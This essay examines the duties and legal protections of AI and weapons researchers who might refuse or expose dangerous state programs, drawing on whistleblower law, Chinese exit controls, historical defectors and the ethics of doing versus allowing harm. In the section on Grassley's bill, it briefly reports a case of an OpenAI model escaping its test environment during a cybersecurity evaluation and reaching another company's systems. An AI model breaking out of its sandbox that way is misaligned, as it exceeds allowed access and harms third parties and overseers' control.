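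Defenders of the present law argue that an employee lacks the full context and cannot know what an enemy might learn from a document. They add that if every employee with a clearance could decide which secrets to keep, elected governments could keep none. Critics reply that the officials who classify a document may be the ones it incriminates, and that a law which ignores motive treats someone who warns the public like someone who sells secrets to a hostile state. A judge could answer much of the first argument by allowing a public-interest defence only when the defendant had tried the official channels and had released no more than the warning required.

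Canada has had a defence of roughly this kind since 2001. It applies to certain people whom the law binds permanently to secrecy, and in most cases they must first report the wrongdoing internally and then to an oversight body. Britain has no such defence. In 2002 its highest court held that David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, could not use a public interest defence against charges under the Official Secrets Act, and he later went to prison. Liberal democracies differ considerably on this point, and a country can keep military secrets without taking the American position.

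### Ellsberg, Drake and Snowden

Daniel Ellsberg was a military analyst at the RAND Corporation who had worked on American nuclear war plans. In 1969 he began copying the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and *The New York Times* started publishing it in June 1971. Prosecutors charged him with theft, conspiracy and violations of the Espionage Act, and he faced up to 115 years in prison. When his lawyer asked him at the trial why he had copied the papers, the prosecution objected and the judge did not let him answer.

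Ellsberg went free because the government had broken the law in pursuing him. Agents working for the White House had burgled his psychiatrist's office in search of damaging material, and the government had recorded his conversations on a wiretap. The judge dismissed all the charges in May 1973. The public came to approve of the leak, but no court ruled that he had been right to do it. Ellsberg spent the next fifty years writing and campaigning, mostly against nuclear weapons, and died in 2023 at 92.

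Thomas Drake, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), first raised concerns about an expensive surveillance project and warrantless spying through official channels, going to superiors, investigators and congressional staff. He then contacted a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*, and says he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his house in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping documents. The charges carried up to 35 years in prison in total.

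The prosecutors asked the court to keep Drake's whistleblowing out of the trial. The case collapsed in June 2011, days before trial, because the government did not want to reveal material it needed as evidence. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding the authorised use of a computer, and received a year's probation and community service. The judge sharply criticised the government for making him wait so long. Drake had already lost his career in intelligence, and he took a job in an Apple store.

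In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a huge number of documents about the agency's surveillance, including its collection of Americans' phone records. Prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two Espionage Act offences, each with a maximum of ten years in prison. He has not stood trial, because he left the country before the first articles appeared and has since lived in Russia. He has said he would return if he could argue to a jury that the disclosures served the public, a defence American law does not allow. The charges remained even after a federal appeals court found the phone-records program unlawful in 2015 and Congress ended it in that form.

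Ellsberg wrote in 2013 that Snowden had been right to leave the United States. Ellsberg had been free on bail before his own trial and had spoken to the press almost daily, but he expected that Snowden would have awaited trial in isolation.

None of the three served a sentence in an American prison, but that should give a researcher little comfort. Ellsberg went free because of a burglary, Drake because the government was reluctant to disclose evidence, and Snowden because he was out of the country. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor's employee who sent a single classified report on Russian election interference to a news website, was sentenced to five years and three months in 2018. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, was sentenced to 35 years in 2013 for a much larger leak and served about seven before President Obama shortened the sentence. A researcher deciding whether to expose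 a program cannot know which of these outcomes to expect. Unlike an engineer who resigns, she risks a penalty that many people would place beyond the cost limit.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked for patterns across a wider range of cases. They drew 30 names at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. For each person, they filled in 58 data fields using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. About three quarters are American, and a fifth are from intelligence, the most common industry.

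Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of these people. The lower figure includes only clear cases of retaliation, and the higher one adds cases where the record is uncertain. Between 27% and 37% were harassed, and 20–30% were unjustly dismissed. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40% and helped 17–30%. Four people, or 13%, are known to have received death threats, and three of them worked for private companies. Most of the sample were mid-level employees or executives, who had good positions to lose.

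Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Only four tried to remain anonymous, and investigators identified two of them, Manning and Winner.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who managed to report something and whose cases became well known, so it leaves out anyone who resigned without reporting. Retaliation makes a better news story, so well-known cases may exaggerate how common it is, but the sample also misses people who were silenced early, as the Soviet and German records do. The sample is also small. Four death threats in a random sample of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 30% among the people on the lists, and would be weaker evidence about everyone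 else. None of the cases concerns an AI company's safety warnings.

Still, the figures show that retaliation is common enough, even in a democracy with courts and a free press, that a researcher would be naive to expect none. But perhaps half of these well-known whistleblowers escaped lasting harm to their careers, so a researcher cannot assume that ruin is certain and conclude that she has no duty to speak.

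### Which AI staff the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for making certain reports to certain recipients. Most cover reports of lawbreaking. This suits fraud better than AI, where the most alarming risks may come from legal conduct. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, made this complaint in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

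| Who | What the law mainly protects | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and safety staff at large AI developers in California | Reports of catastrophic danger to officials or responsible managers, under SB 53 | Lesser dangers; reports to the press |
| Other employees of those developers | Reports of lawbreaking, under general state law | Dangers that break no law |
| Employees of Pentagon contractors | Reports of lawbreaking or serious public danger to Congress, inspectors general or certain officials | Intelligence work; reports to the press |
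| Staff of US intelligence agencies and their contractors | Reports through approved secret channels | No right to sue over retaliation; reports to the press |
| Workers in the European Union, including contractors | Reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act | Military and national-security AI; classified information |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law with protections specifically for staff at the most advanced AI developers. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A risk is catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

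*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks. It excludes contractors who test models and engineers on other teams who notice a problem. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. This may be the most important gap for someone worried about a national AI program, because the government will usually maintain that its program is lawful.

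Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover more than current law. It would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached another company's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. Under Grassley's bill, she would need only a reasonable belief in the danger.

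The bill has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Lawmakers were still pressing for additions to that bill in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the protections do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, their sponsors will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a separate House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years. That could weaken SB 53 before a federal replacement exists.

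People debating AI bills tend to overlook a federal law that already protects employees of Pentagon contractors from reprisals if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees must report to recipients such as a member of Congress or the Pentagon's inspector general, and must send anything classified by a secure route. An engineer at Google who worked on the classified agreement might be able to use this law, unless her work was for an intelligence agency.

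The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. But the AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so this extension of the directive does not cover most national AI programs. British law protects most workers, including DeepMind's London staff, when they report a danger to health or safety, unless the disclosure is itself a crime.

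Intelligence staff have the weakest legal protection. The main federal whistleblower law in the United States excludes the intelligence agencies. A presidential directive in 2012 and later legislation forbid retaliation against intelligence employees who report to a supervisor, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. The directive did not cover contractors such as Snowden, and Congress closed that gap only in 2018. Someone who suffers retaliation still cannot sue and must seek a remedy from inspectors general and the agencies. An agency can also withdraw her security clearance, a decision that courts rarely review on its merits. A researcher whose whole field is classified can lose her career that way without being formally dismissed.

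## What can researchers do in a state that controls who may leave?

An American researcher who loses her security clearance can still travel abroad, but some of the leading people in AI in China need official permission to do so. Government agencies there have begun to require it for people whose AI work they consider strategically important, including some at Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), a report of 26 May that relies on anonymous sources.

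Beijing had restricted travel by academics, public employees and managers of state companies for years. The focus on AI was new, as was the extension of controls to some founders, researchers and executives at private firms (Nusca, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026). Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials choose people by their relevance to national technology priorities rather than by job title alone. A researcher therefore can't tell from her contract whether she needs permission.

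Officials had already used a travel ban in a dispute over AI that spring. Meta had bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots and a Singapore headquarters, for about $2 billion. In April Beijing told Meta to undo the purchase, and it stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

By September the controls also applied to some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September that some AI and semiconductor executives had learned their spouses and children also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short trip. This was not a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of all restricted staff. Officials reportedly plan to add more people. A researcher allowed to attend a conference alone now has to consider that her family may be unable to join her if she stays abroad.

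### What Article 4 allows

China also has a regulation on leaving the country, State Council Order No. 841, which came into force on 15 September. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central departments may forbid a Chinese citizen to leave if that person breaks export-control rules, rules on importing and exporting technology, or "other regulations" in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives this rule in Chinese and English.

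The rule has two conditions, a violation and a possible danger. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer, and that the order creates no general system of exit approval. China's internet regulator also assured the public that the order targets illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export*, 2026).

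Both conditions are loose, however. The words "other regulations" leave the list of relevant rules open, and officials need only find that the violation "may" cause danger. Article 4 requires no earlier penalty or court ruling before a technology ban, whereas it lets immigration officers ban someone for passport fraud only after she has served a period of detention for it. A technology ban also has no fixed term, while a ban for passport fraud lasts between six months and three years.

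Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou explains a training method by phone to a former classmate in Toronto. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, remote access and cloud storage could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. If the method is controlled, she may have broken export rules without carrying anything across a border. She could also break them by sending foreign experts the test results that convinced her a system was dangerous.

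Under Article 6, officials must tell a banned person in writing what she did, which law applies and how she can challenge the decision. They may skip this if telling her could affect national security or a criminal investigation. For somebody in a national AI program, the exception could easily cover her whole case.

Even a researcher who has broken no rule can be barred from leaving. The general exit law, in force since 2013, already lets central departments stop a citizen who may endanger national security or interests, without requiring a violation. The 全国人大常委会 (1985), the standing committee of China's legislature, included a similar clause in an earlier exit law. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control body, interprets the new order itself as a clear legal basis for bans wherever there is a threat to national security, with or without a breach of export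 rules. The wording of the technology rule favours Song and Guan's narrower reading, but the 2013 law makes the disagreement matter less to a researcher trying to leave.

### Approvals that nobody has published

The travel approvals that Bloomberg described in May are separate from Order No. 841. They began months before the order took effect, and they reportedly apply to people because of their work. The accounts come from anonymous sources, but if they are right, the government already does informally what Song and Guan think the published technology rule does not allow.

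It is unclear what happens to someone who ignores the requirement. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's own approval procedure from a formal ban enforced at the border. Someone who travels without the employer's approval risks discipline at work, while border officers will turn back anyone under a formal ban. The reports do not show which of these the AI approvals resemble, and the approvals may differ from firm to firm. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) uses "exit regulation" to cover implicit as well as explicit measures, which fits the situation well. A researcher can at least try to appeal against a written ban, but she has much less to appeal against if an official never answers her request.

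Article 4 also affects Chinese researchers who are already abroad. If a citizen breaks the law abroad in a way that endangers national security or interests, officials can stop her from leaving China again for six months to three years after she returns. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) objects that this process involves "no court, no charges, no defense, and no verdict", and that the person may not learn of the ban until she has crossed the border. The Soviet Union stopped Kapitsa from leaving in much the same way when he visited his mother in 1934. A Chinese scientist in Zurich who speaks publicly about a program at home would have to wonder whether she could safely visit her parents.

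### What remains possible inside China

Chinese labour law lets most employees resign with thirty days' notice. People who handle state secrets need approval to go abroad, and for a period after they leave their posts, the law limits their travel and the jobs they can take. Most AI staff at private companies can therefore lawfully refuse work by resigning, but they face difficulty if they try to leave the country. Published accounts describe the travel controls as a way to keep technology in China and include no cases of officials punishing someone for declining a project.

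A researcher can still refuse at little personal risk by turning down a transfer to a military project, moving to consumer software, or staying and doing less than she is asked to. Unlike Turner, who publicly explained why he left Google DeepMind, she usually cannot give her reasons in public, so her refusal will seldom persuade anyone else. A young engineer can also leave China before officials take an interest in her. Bloomberg suggested in September that the controls may push some engineers to choose early between sensitive work at home and a career abroad. At that age, though, few know enough about any program to judge whether it is dangerous.

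Exposing a program is far more dangerous. Under Chinese criminal law, anyone who supplies state secrets to foreigners faces prison or, in the gravest cases, death. In 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a former employee of a cryptography institute, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign spy agency. Huang wanted money, so his case is weak evidence of how a court would sentence someone who leaked to prevent a catastrophe. But the law contains no public-interest defence for such a person.

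### Russia's hypersonics researchers

Russia's recent treason cases involve scientists who had not refused anything. At the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, researchers study flight at more than five times the speed of sound, which Russia uses in its newest missiles. The FSB, Russia's security service, arrested Anatoly Maslov in June 2022, the institute's director Alexander Shiplyuk that August, and Valery Zvegintsev the following spring. After closed trials, judges sentenced Maslov, who was 77, to 14 years in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 years that September.

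The men's colleagues protested in an open letter in May 2023. They wrote that the institute's own experts had checked the papers and conference talks for secrets and found none, and that promising young people were leaving the field. Shiplyuk reportedly maintained that the information in his case was freely available online. The trials were secret, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence, and one of the men may have passed on something he should not have. Still, the state had long rewarded them for publishing abroad and meeting foreign colleagues.

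An earlier defendant, Viktor Kudryavtsev, refused to testify against a former student, Roman Kovalev, when investigators pressed him to do so in return for better treatment. Kudryavtsev was an aerodynamics specialist near Moscow who had worked on a European research project with an institute in Belgium. The FSB arrested him in 2018, when he was 74, and he died of cancer in 2021 before his trial. Kovalev had by then received a seven-year sentence.

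These prosecutions complicate the usual estimate of what a researcher loses by refusing. Her loss is the difference between what happens if she refuses and what would have happened if she had stayed. If loyal work on hypersonics can also end in a prison colony, a Russian physicist may lose less by leaving the field than it seems, or may even be safer. Warning a foreigner about a program becomes more dangerous, because the FSB has treated ordinary scientific contact as treason. In April 2023 Russia raised the maximum penalty for treason from 20 years to life in prison. It can also bar people who have had access to important secrets from going abroad for five years after their last access, and sometimes for ten.

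### Pasechnik's defection

The Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik got out and told what he knew. He directed the Institute of Ultra-Pure Biochemical Preparations in Leningrad, part of Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical business. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons and denied having any. In October 1989 Pasechnik travelled to Paris to buy laboratory equipment, contacted the British embassy and was soon in London.

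Pasechnik told British intelligence officers that the program was about ten times as large as Western governments had suspected, and that it was working on plague that antibiotics could not cure. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about it. In January 1991 British and American inspectors visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed and ordered an end to it. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States that year and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders cannot be sure how completely the work stopped.

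Pasechnik defected and exposed the program, and each act depended on the other. If he had only resigned, Biopreparat could have appointed another director. Sending a warning from Leningrad would have risked execution, and British officials might have dismissed an anonymous letter about a plague weapon, as they nearly dismissed the Oslo Report. Once he was in London, they could question him for months.

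Pasechnik could defect because his superiors trusted him to go to Paris. China's approval system makes such a trip less likely, since officials review travel by the people whose knowledge would matter most. Britain also had strong reasons to take Pasechnik in, and a witness who knew less could not count on quick asylum.

### When the new employer is a rival

Pasechnik had committed treason under Soviet law. The philosopher Cécile Fabre defends some treason of this kind in *Spying Through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She argues that citizens owe their state no loyalty in violating other people's fundamental rights. They may pass its secrets to foreigners when this is necessary to prevent serious violations, and she thinks they sometimes have a duty to. On her account, such treason is justified, not merely excused. Pasechnik is an easy case for this view, because a plague weapon would kill large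 numbers of civilians and his own government had promised not to make one.

Under Fabre's argument, it also matters who receives the secrets, because she defends espionage only as a means to a just foreign policy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb because he wanted a second state to have the weapon. A defence of Fuchs on Fabre's grounds would have to show that giving Stalin the bomb protected people from a serious wrong. Some of his sympathisers have said that it did, because it deterred the United States from using the bomb again, but Fuchs was taking an enormous risk with other people's lives by relying on that prediction.

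Fuchs kept working at Los Alamos while he spied, so he did not refuse the work. A defector's case can be less clear. A Chinese researcher might leave a military AI program and join a company in California that builds similar systems for the Pentagon. If she objected to the Chinese government having such power, she has refused, and her new job is consistent with her reasons. But if she believed that nobody could control such systems, she has resumed the work she condemned, now for another government. In that case, her departure is not a refusal in any sense that makes the world safer, and her knowledge may help her new employer move faster.

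Pasechnik avoided this problem because Britain had abandoned its own biological weapons decades earlier and he spent most of his remaining career in public-health research. A defecting AI researcher could try to do the same by taking civilian work and telling foreign governments about failed safety tests but not training methods. She could not fully separate warning from helping, because anyone who hears that a rival's system can do something alarming also learns that it is possible. Houtermans's wartime message shows how a warning about one country's program can become advice to another to speed up its own.

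### What can fairly be asked in each kind of state

| | Liberal democracies | Closed states |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful exit | Nearly always open | Officials can refuse it, sometimes without giving reasons |
| Likely penalty | Lost pay or career for resigning; prison for leaking secrets | Lost career or a travel ban for open refusal; long imprisonment or death for leaking secrets |
| Independent courts | Yes, though judges often defer on national security | No, and trials about secrets are usually closed |
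| Effect on relatives | Lost income, sometimes a forced move | Also travel limits, dismissal or police pressure |
| Chance of being heard | Fair, through the press, legislators and courts | Small at home, better abroad |

People can reasonably expect a well-paid engineer in London to resign from a program that threatens many lives, but they cannot expect a researcher in Hangzhou to defect from one, because she may never see her family again and could go to prison if she fails. But the risk also depends on the act. Declining a transfer to a military team may harm her little more than it would harm the Londoner, and an American who leaks classified information could go to prison for years. Working in the more dangerous country therefore weakens the case for a duty to expose the program or flee much more than it weakens the case for a duty to decline the work. Whether a researcher may put relatives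 at risk by doing any of these things is a separate question.

A warning that no newspaper at home will print does less good, so it is harder to demand that anyone risk her life to give it. But secrecy also makes each witness harder to replace, which strengthens the case for speaking out. American journalists could have learned of Google's Pentagon contract from any of several employees, while Western governments had no other source like Pasechnik in 1989.

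Some defenders of military AI work argue that if only researchers in democracies can safely refuse, refusal will weaken democratic programs and leave their rivals untouched. This is a serious argument if the danger is that a dictatorship will get ahead, but a much weaker one if the danger is a system that its makers cannot control, because a second such system built by a democracy does not protect anyone from the first.

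Several cases don't fit the table well. A junior Chinese engineer whom no agency has noticed may be able to emigrate as freely as a German. American staff with security clearances generally need their agency's approval for private foreign travel, but those who travel without it risk losing their clearance and are not prevented from leaving. In 2013 the United States cancelled Snowden's passport, which helped strand him in Moscow.

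Israel has an elected government and independent courts, but it treated Mordechai Vanunu much as a closed state would. Vanunu, a technician at the nuclear centre near Dimona, gave photographs and details of Israel's secret weapons program to *The Sunday Times* in London in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome, abducted him and took him back to Israel, where a court convicted him of treason and espionage after a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than half of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, the government has repeatedly renewed an order forbidding him to leave the country, and the Supreme Court has rejected his appeals against it.

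## Does personal cost excuse silence sooner than it excuses taking part?

Mordechai Vanunu had worked at Dimona for about nine years before he exposed Israel's nuclear weapons program. Someone who thinks the program was wrong could have asked him both to stop helping with it and to tell the world about it. Many people would find it easier to demand that he stop helping, even if each act had led to the same time in prison. They share a common view in ethics, that a person must accept a greater loss to avoid doing harm than to prevent harm by others. If that view is right, some losses excuse a researcher from exposing a program but not from refusing to work on it.

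### Why doing harm needs a stronger excuse

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) defends the common view with two cases about Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches a hospital soon. In one, a boulder is rolling towards a trapped man, Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. In the other, the boulder is blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may leave the rolling boulder alone but may not push the one in the road, although his life is at stake both times. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of Woollard's later book, Blair (2015) says that a personal loss that permits me to let someone come to harm may not permit me to do the same harm to him.

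Woollard's reason is that people's bodies belong to them. Victor's body would be common property if others could injure him whenever they had more to gain than he had to lose, or if he had to put it at the service of anyone who needed it more. For his body to belong to him, others must be forbidden to harm him, and he must be allowed not to help them when helping would take a great sacrifice. Applied to a weapons program, the argument is that a researcher may not injure strangers to protect her career, because their bodies are theirs, but she need not give up ten years of her life for them, because those years are hers.

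The risk of personal loss does not always excuse silence. Blair reports that Woollard expects people to make large one-off sacrifices for strangers in an emergency, such as breaking an arm while saving a child from drowning. Most people who expose a program do so once in a lifetime, so her argument would not excuse a researcher who kept quiet to save a bonus, or perhaps even a job. It is harder to demand that a researcher accept prison, because a prisoner loses control of her own body for years.

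### Does a weapons researcher do harm or enable it?

An AI researcher is seldom as directly involved in a death as Bob is when he has his hands on the boulder, because an officer usually decides whether to use her software. Woollard leaves open whether people do harm when it reaches the victim wholly through someone else's free decision. Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, add a category called enabling harm between doing and allowing it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains the category with their example of a cart on a hill. Sue does harm if she pushes the cart and it hits Bill, and she allows harm if she fails to block a cart that is already rolling. She enables harm if she removes a rock that would have stopped the cart, because she has acted but no unbroken physical process connects her act to Bill's injury.

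Barry and Øverland think a person must bear the greatest burden to avoid doing harm, less to avoid enabling it, and the least to prevent harm she has no part in. Enablers owe more than bystanders because the victims would have been safe without the enablers. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, gives the example of a rich country that sells arms to a regime that terrorises its own people, and he regards knowingly supplying the means of harm as a particularly bad kind of enabling. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry*, compares weapons engineers with accessories and conspirators, who share responsibility for someone else's crime. But he does not hold an engineer responsible when an army turns a normal weapon on civilians.

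If most AI researchers enable harm rather than do it, the gap between their duty to refuse and their duty to expose is narrower than the gap between killing and letting die. But details can change whether an act counts as enabling harm or doing it. Suppose an engineer disables a filter that stops a drone from firing at ambulances. Barry and Øverland would say she enables harm, like someone who takes the rock out of the cart's path. Woollard thinks removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim, as when Bob drives away Victor's own car while it is shielding him. If the patients in the ambulances have a right to the filter's protection, as the laws of war suggest, then on this view the engineer has done them harm.

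People's judgments about whether someone does harm also shift with what it would cost her to avoid it. They are readier to say that Sue harmed Bill by removing the rock if she knew what would happen and could easily have left it alone. But if a low cost makes us call an act "doing harm", it is partly circular to argue that someone must bear a high cost because she is doing harm. This objection doesn't apply when Sue pushes the cart, because everybody agrees that she does harm, whatever it would cost her not to. It can apply to weapons research, which is not such a clear case.

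### Singer, Scheffler and Kagan

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, consider doing harm no worse than allowing it. Peter Singer's most demanding principle requires us to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Few losses short of death are comparable to a stranger's death, so under this principle a researcher who could save one life by leaking a document would have to accept years in prison.

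Barry and Øverland (2011) reply in *How Much for the Child?* that Singer's drowning child example does not support such a strong principle, because the rescuer loses only clean clothes and some time. They ask what we would think if the rescuer would lose a leg, either to a crocodile or to a surgeon who could save the child only with a serum made from it. They would probably ask a rescuer to give up a finger but not a leg, a limit they call "moderate" cost. They also would not require a man to give most of his retirement savings to neighbours who cannot pay for their child's treatment.

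Singer takes a counter-example from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a man can save a child only by letting a runaway trolley wreck the Bugatti in which he has invested most of his savings. Most people think he must save the child. Barry and Øverland agree, but they explain his duty by the foolish risk he took in keeping his savings in a car. This is the weakest step in their argument, because being careless with money does not normally give strangers a claim to it. The dispute matters to people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his OpenAI shares when he refused to promise silence.

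In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Scheffler (1982) looks for a middle position by letting each person count her own interests M times as heavily as other people's, though he doesn't say exactly how large M should be. She may do what she prefers unless a better alternative would spare others more than M times what she would lose by choosing it. She may also make the sacrifice when it isn't required.

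Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, objects that this permits too much. If M is large enough to let me keep $10,000 that could save a stranger's life, it is also large enough to let me kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000. In an essay added to a later edition, Scheffler answered that the two sacrifices are not really equal, because a murderer also faces fear, shame and the risk of prison. He added that refraining from harming people leaves someone free to do almost anything else, while helping them takes time and money.

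This reply works well in the uncle example but badly for weapons laboratories, because a researcher who stays on a lawful program does not risk prison, and her colleagues may admire her for staying. If she refuses, she may lose the only career she has trained for. Scheffler's permission alone therefore cannot explain why she should have to refuse when the same loss would excuse her silence. He considered adding a ban on harming others for one's own ends, which would bring him closer to the common view.

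### The cost limit as a rule

One rule can express all these positions. A researcher must act as long as

C < k × p × H

C is the cost to the researcher, H is the harm to other people, and p is how much her act lowers the chance of that harm. The weight k sets how much other people's losses count relative to hers. For a strict consequentialist, k is always 1, and for Scheffler it is 1/M. On the common view, k is larger for harm she helps cause than for harm she only fails to prevent.

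Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty targeting system will kill 50 civilians who would each have lived another 40 healthy years, so H is 2,000 years. One of its engineers can refuse to finish her part or give the test results to a newspaper. Refusing would lower the chance of the deaths by only 1 percentage point, because her colleagues could probably manage without her. Leaking the results would lower it by 10 points. Losing her career would be as bad for her as losing two years of healthy life, and going to prison for the leak would be as bad as losing six.

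The examples above suggest rough values for k. If Bob must die rather than push a boulder onto Victor, k for direct killing is at least 1. If k for pure rescue is 1/50, someone would have to give up nearly ten months of healthy life to be certain of saving one of these civilians, a loss perhaps comparable to losing a finger. The value for enabling harm should fall somewhere between the two, say at 1/4.

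| Act | k | p | Cost limit (k × p × H) | Cost to her | Must she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1/4 | 1% | 5 years | 2 years | Yes |
| Expose | 1/50 | 10% | 4 years | 6 years | No |

These verdicts match the common view. If the engineer would lose four and a half years whether she refused or exposed the fault, she would still have to refuse but could keep quiet, although exposing the fault would do ten times as much good as refusing. A consequentialist would find that absurd. Woollard could answer that the civilians have a strong claim against her helping to kill them and a much weaker claim to be rescued by her.

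Kagan's objection also arises again with these numbers. If one weight applied to both acts, M would have to be below 10 for her to have a duty to refuse and at least 33 for her to be free to keep quiet, so no value of M would give both results.

Even with two weights, the duty to refuse outlasts the duty to expose only if the extra weight on taking part is greater than the extra effect of speaking out. In the example it is, because the weight is 12.5 times as large and the effect ten times. If a replacement were better prepared, so that refusing lowered the chance of the deaths by only half a percentage point, the limit for refusing would fall to two and a half years. A loss of three years would then excuse her taking part but not her silence. The rule also sets no upper limit on sacrifice, so a large enough H would make any sacrifice a duty.

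### Share in the wrong, or difference made

Replaceability has this effect because the rule measures a researcher's part by the difference she makes. Barry thinks people can be responsible for harm without making a difference to it. If ten people push a boulder onto a crowd when five would have been enough, each contributes to the deaths. He says the same of ten people who separately tip waste into a river and poison a woman downstream. He thinks we would rightly scoff if one of them pleaded that the woman would have died anyway.

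We could instead divide the harm among the people who bring it about. If 100 engineers contribute equally to the targeting system, each is responsible for 20 of the 2,000 years. With k at 1/4, the limit for refusing is again five years. If a perfect replacement is waiting, an engineer makes no difference by refusing, so a limit based on that difference falls to zero, but the limit based on her share stays at five years. Someone who takes no part has no share, so her duty to expose the system still depends on the difference she can make. Counting shares therefore lets the common view hold even when engineers can be replaced.

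If each engineer answers only for a share of the harm, an employer could almost abolish the duty to refuse by hiring more people. With 10,000 engineers instead of 100, the limit for refusing would shrink to about 18 days. Derek Parfit raised a different objection to counting shares in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose it takes four people to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If I join three others, my share is 25 lives, which is more than the ten other people I could save on my own. But someone else is ready to take my place, so Parfit concludes that I should save the ten, because then everybody lives. George's older colleague reasons in the same way when he urges him to take the weapons job. Harming may differ from rescuing, however, because the poisoned woman has a complaint against everyone who poisoned her, whereas the miners do not care who raises the lift.

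Barry and Øverland hold that someone who takes part knowing that she makes no difference has a weaker responsibility than someone who makes a difference, but a much stronger one than someone who isn't involved. In the example, that would put an easily replaced engineer's limit between nothing and five years.

### Theories of whistleblowing

Writers on whistleblowing disagree about whether an employee who keeps quiet merely allows harm or takes part in it. Richard De George, who set out the standard theory in his textbook *Business Ethics*, treats her as a possible rescuer. She is permitted to go public if her firm will seriously harm people, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the internal channels. She has a duty to do so only if she also has convincing documentary evidence and good reason to believe that going public will bring the necessary change. He adds that the chance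 of success must be worth the risk to her, so he already weighs C against p. Few people in secret state programs would have a duty to expose them under these conditions, because the penalties are severe and governments seldom give way.

Michael Davis objected in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this theory fits real whistleblowers badly, since they usually suffer a great deal and seldom prevent the harm. His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* and who testified about the decision after it broke apart in 1986. The seven astronauts were already dead, so he could not have been trying to save them. Davis bases Boisjoly's duty on complicity. He argues that a voluntary member of a legitimate organisation must reveal what she has learned at work if she justifiably and correctly believes that the organisation is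 doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks.

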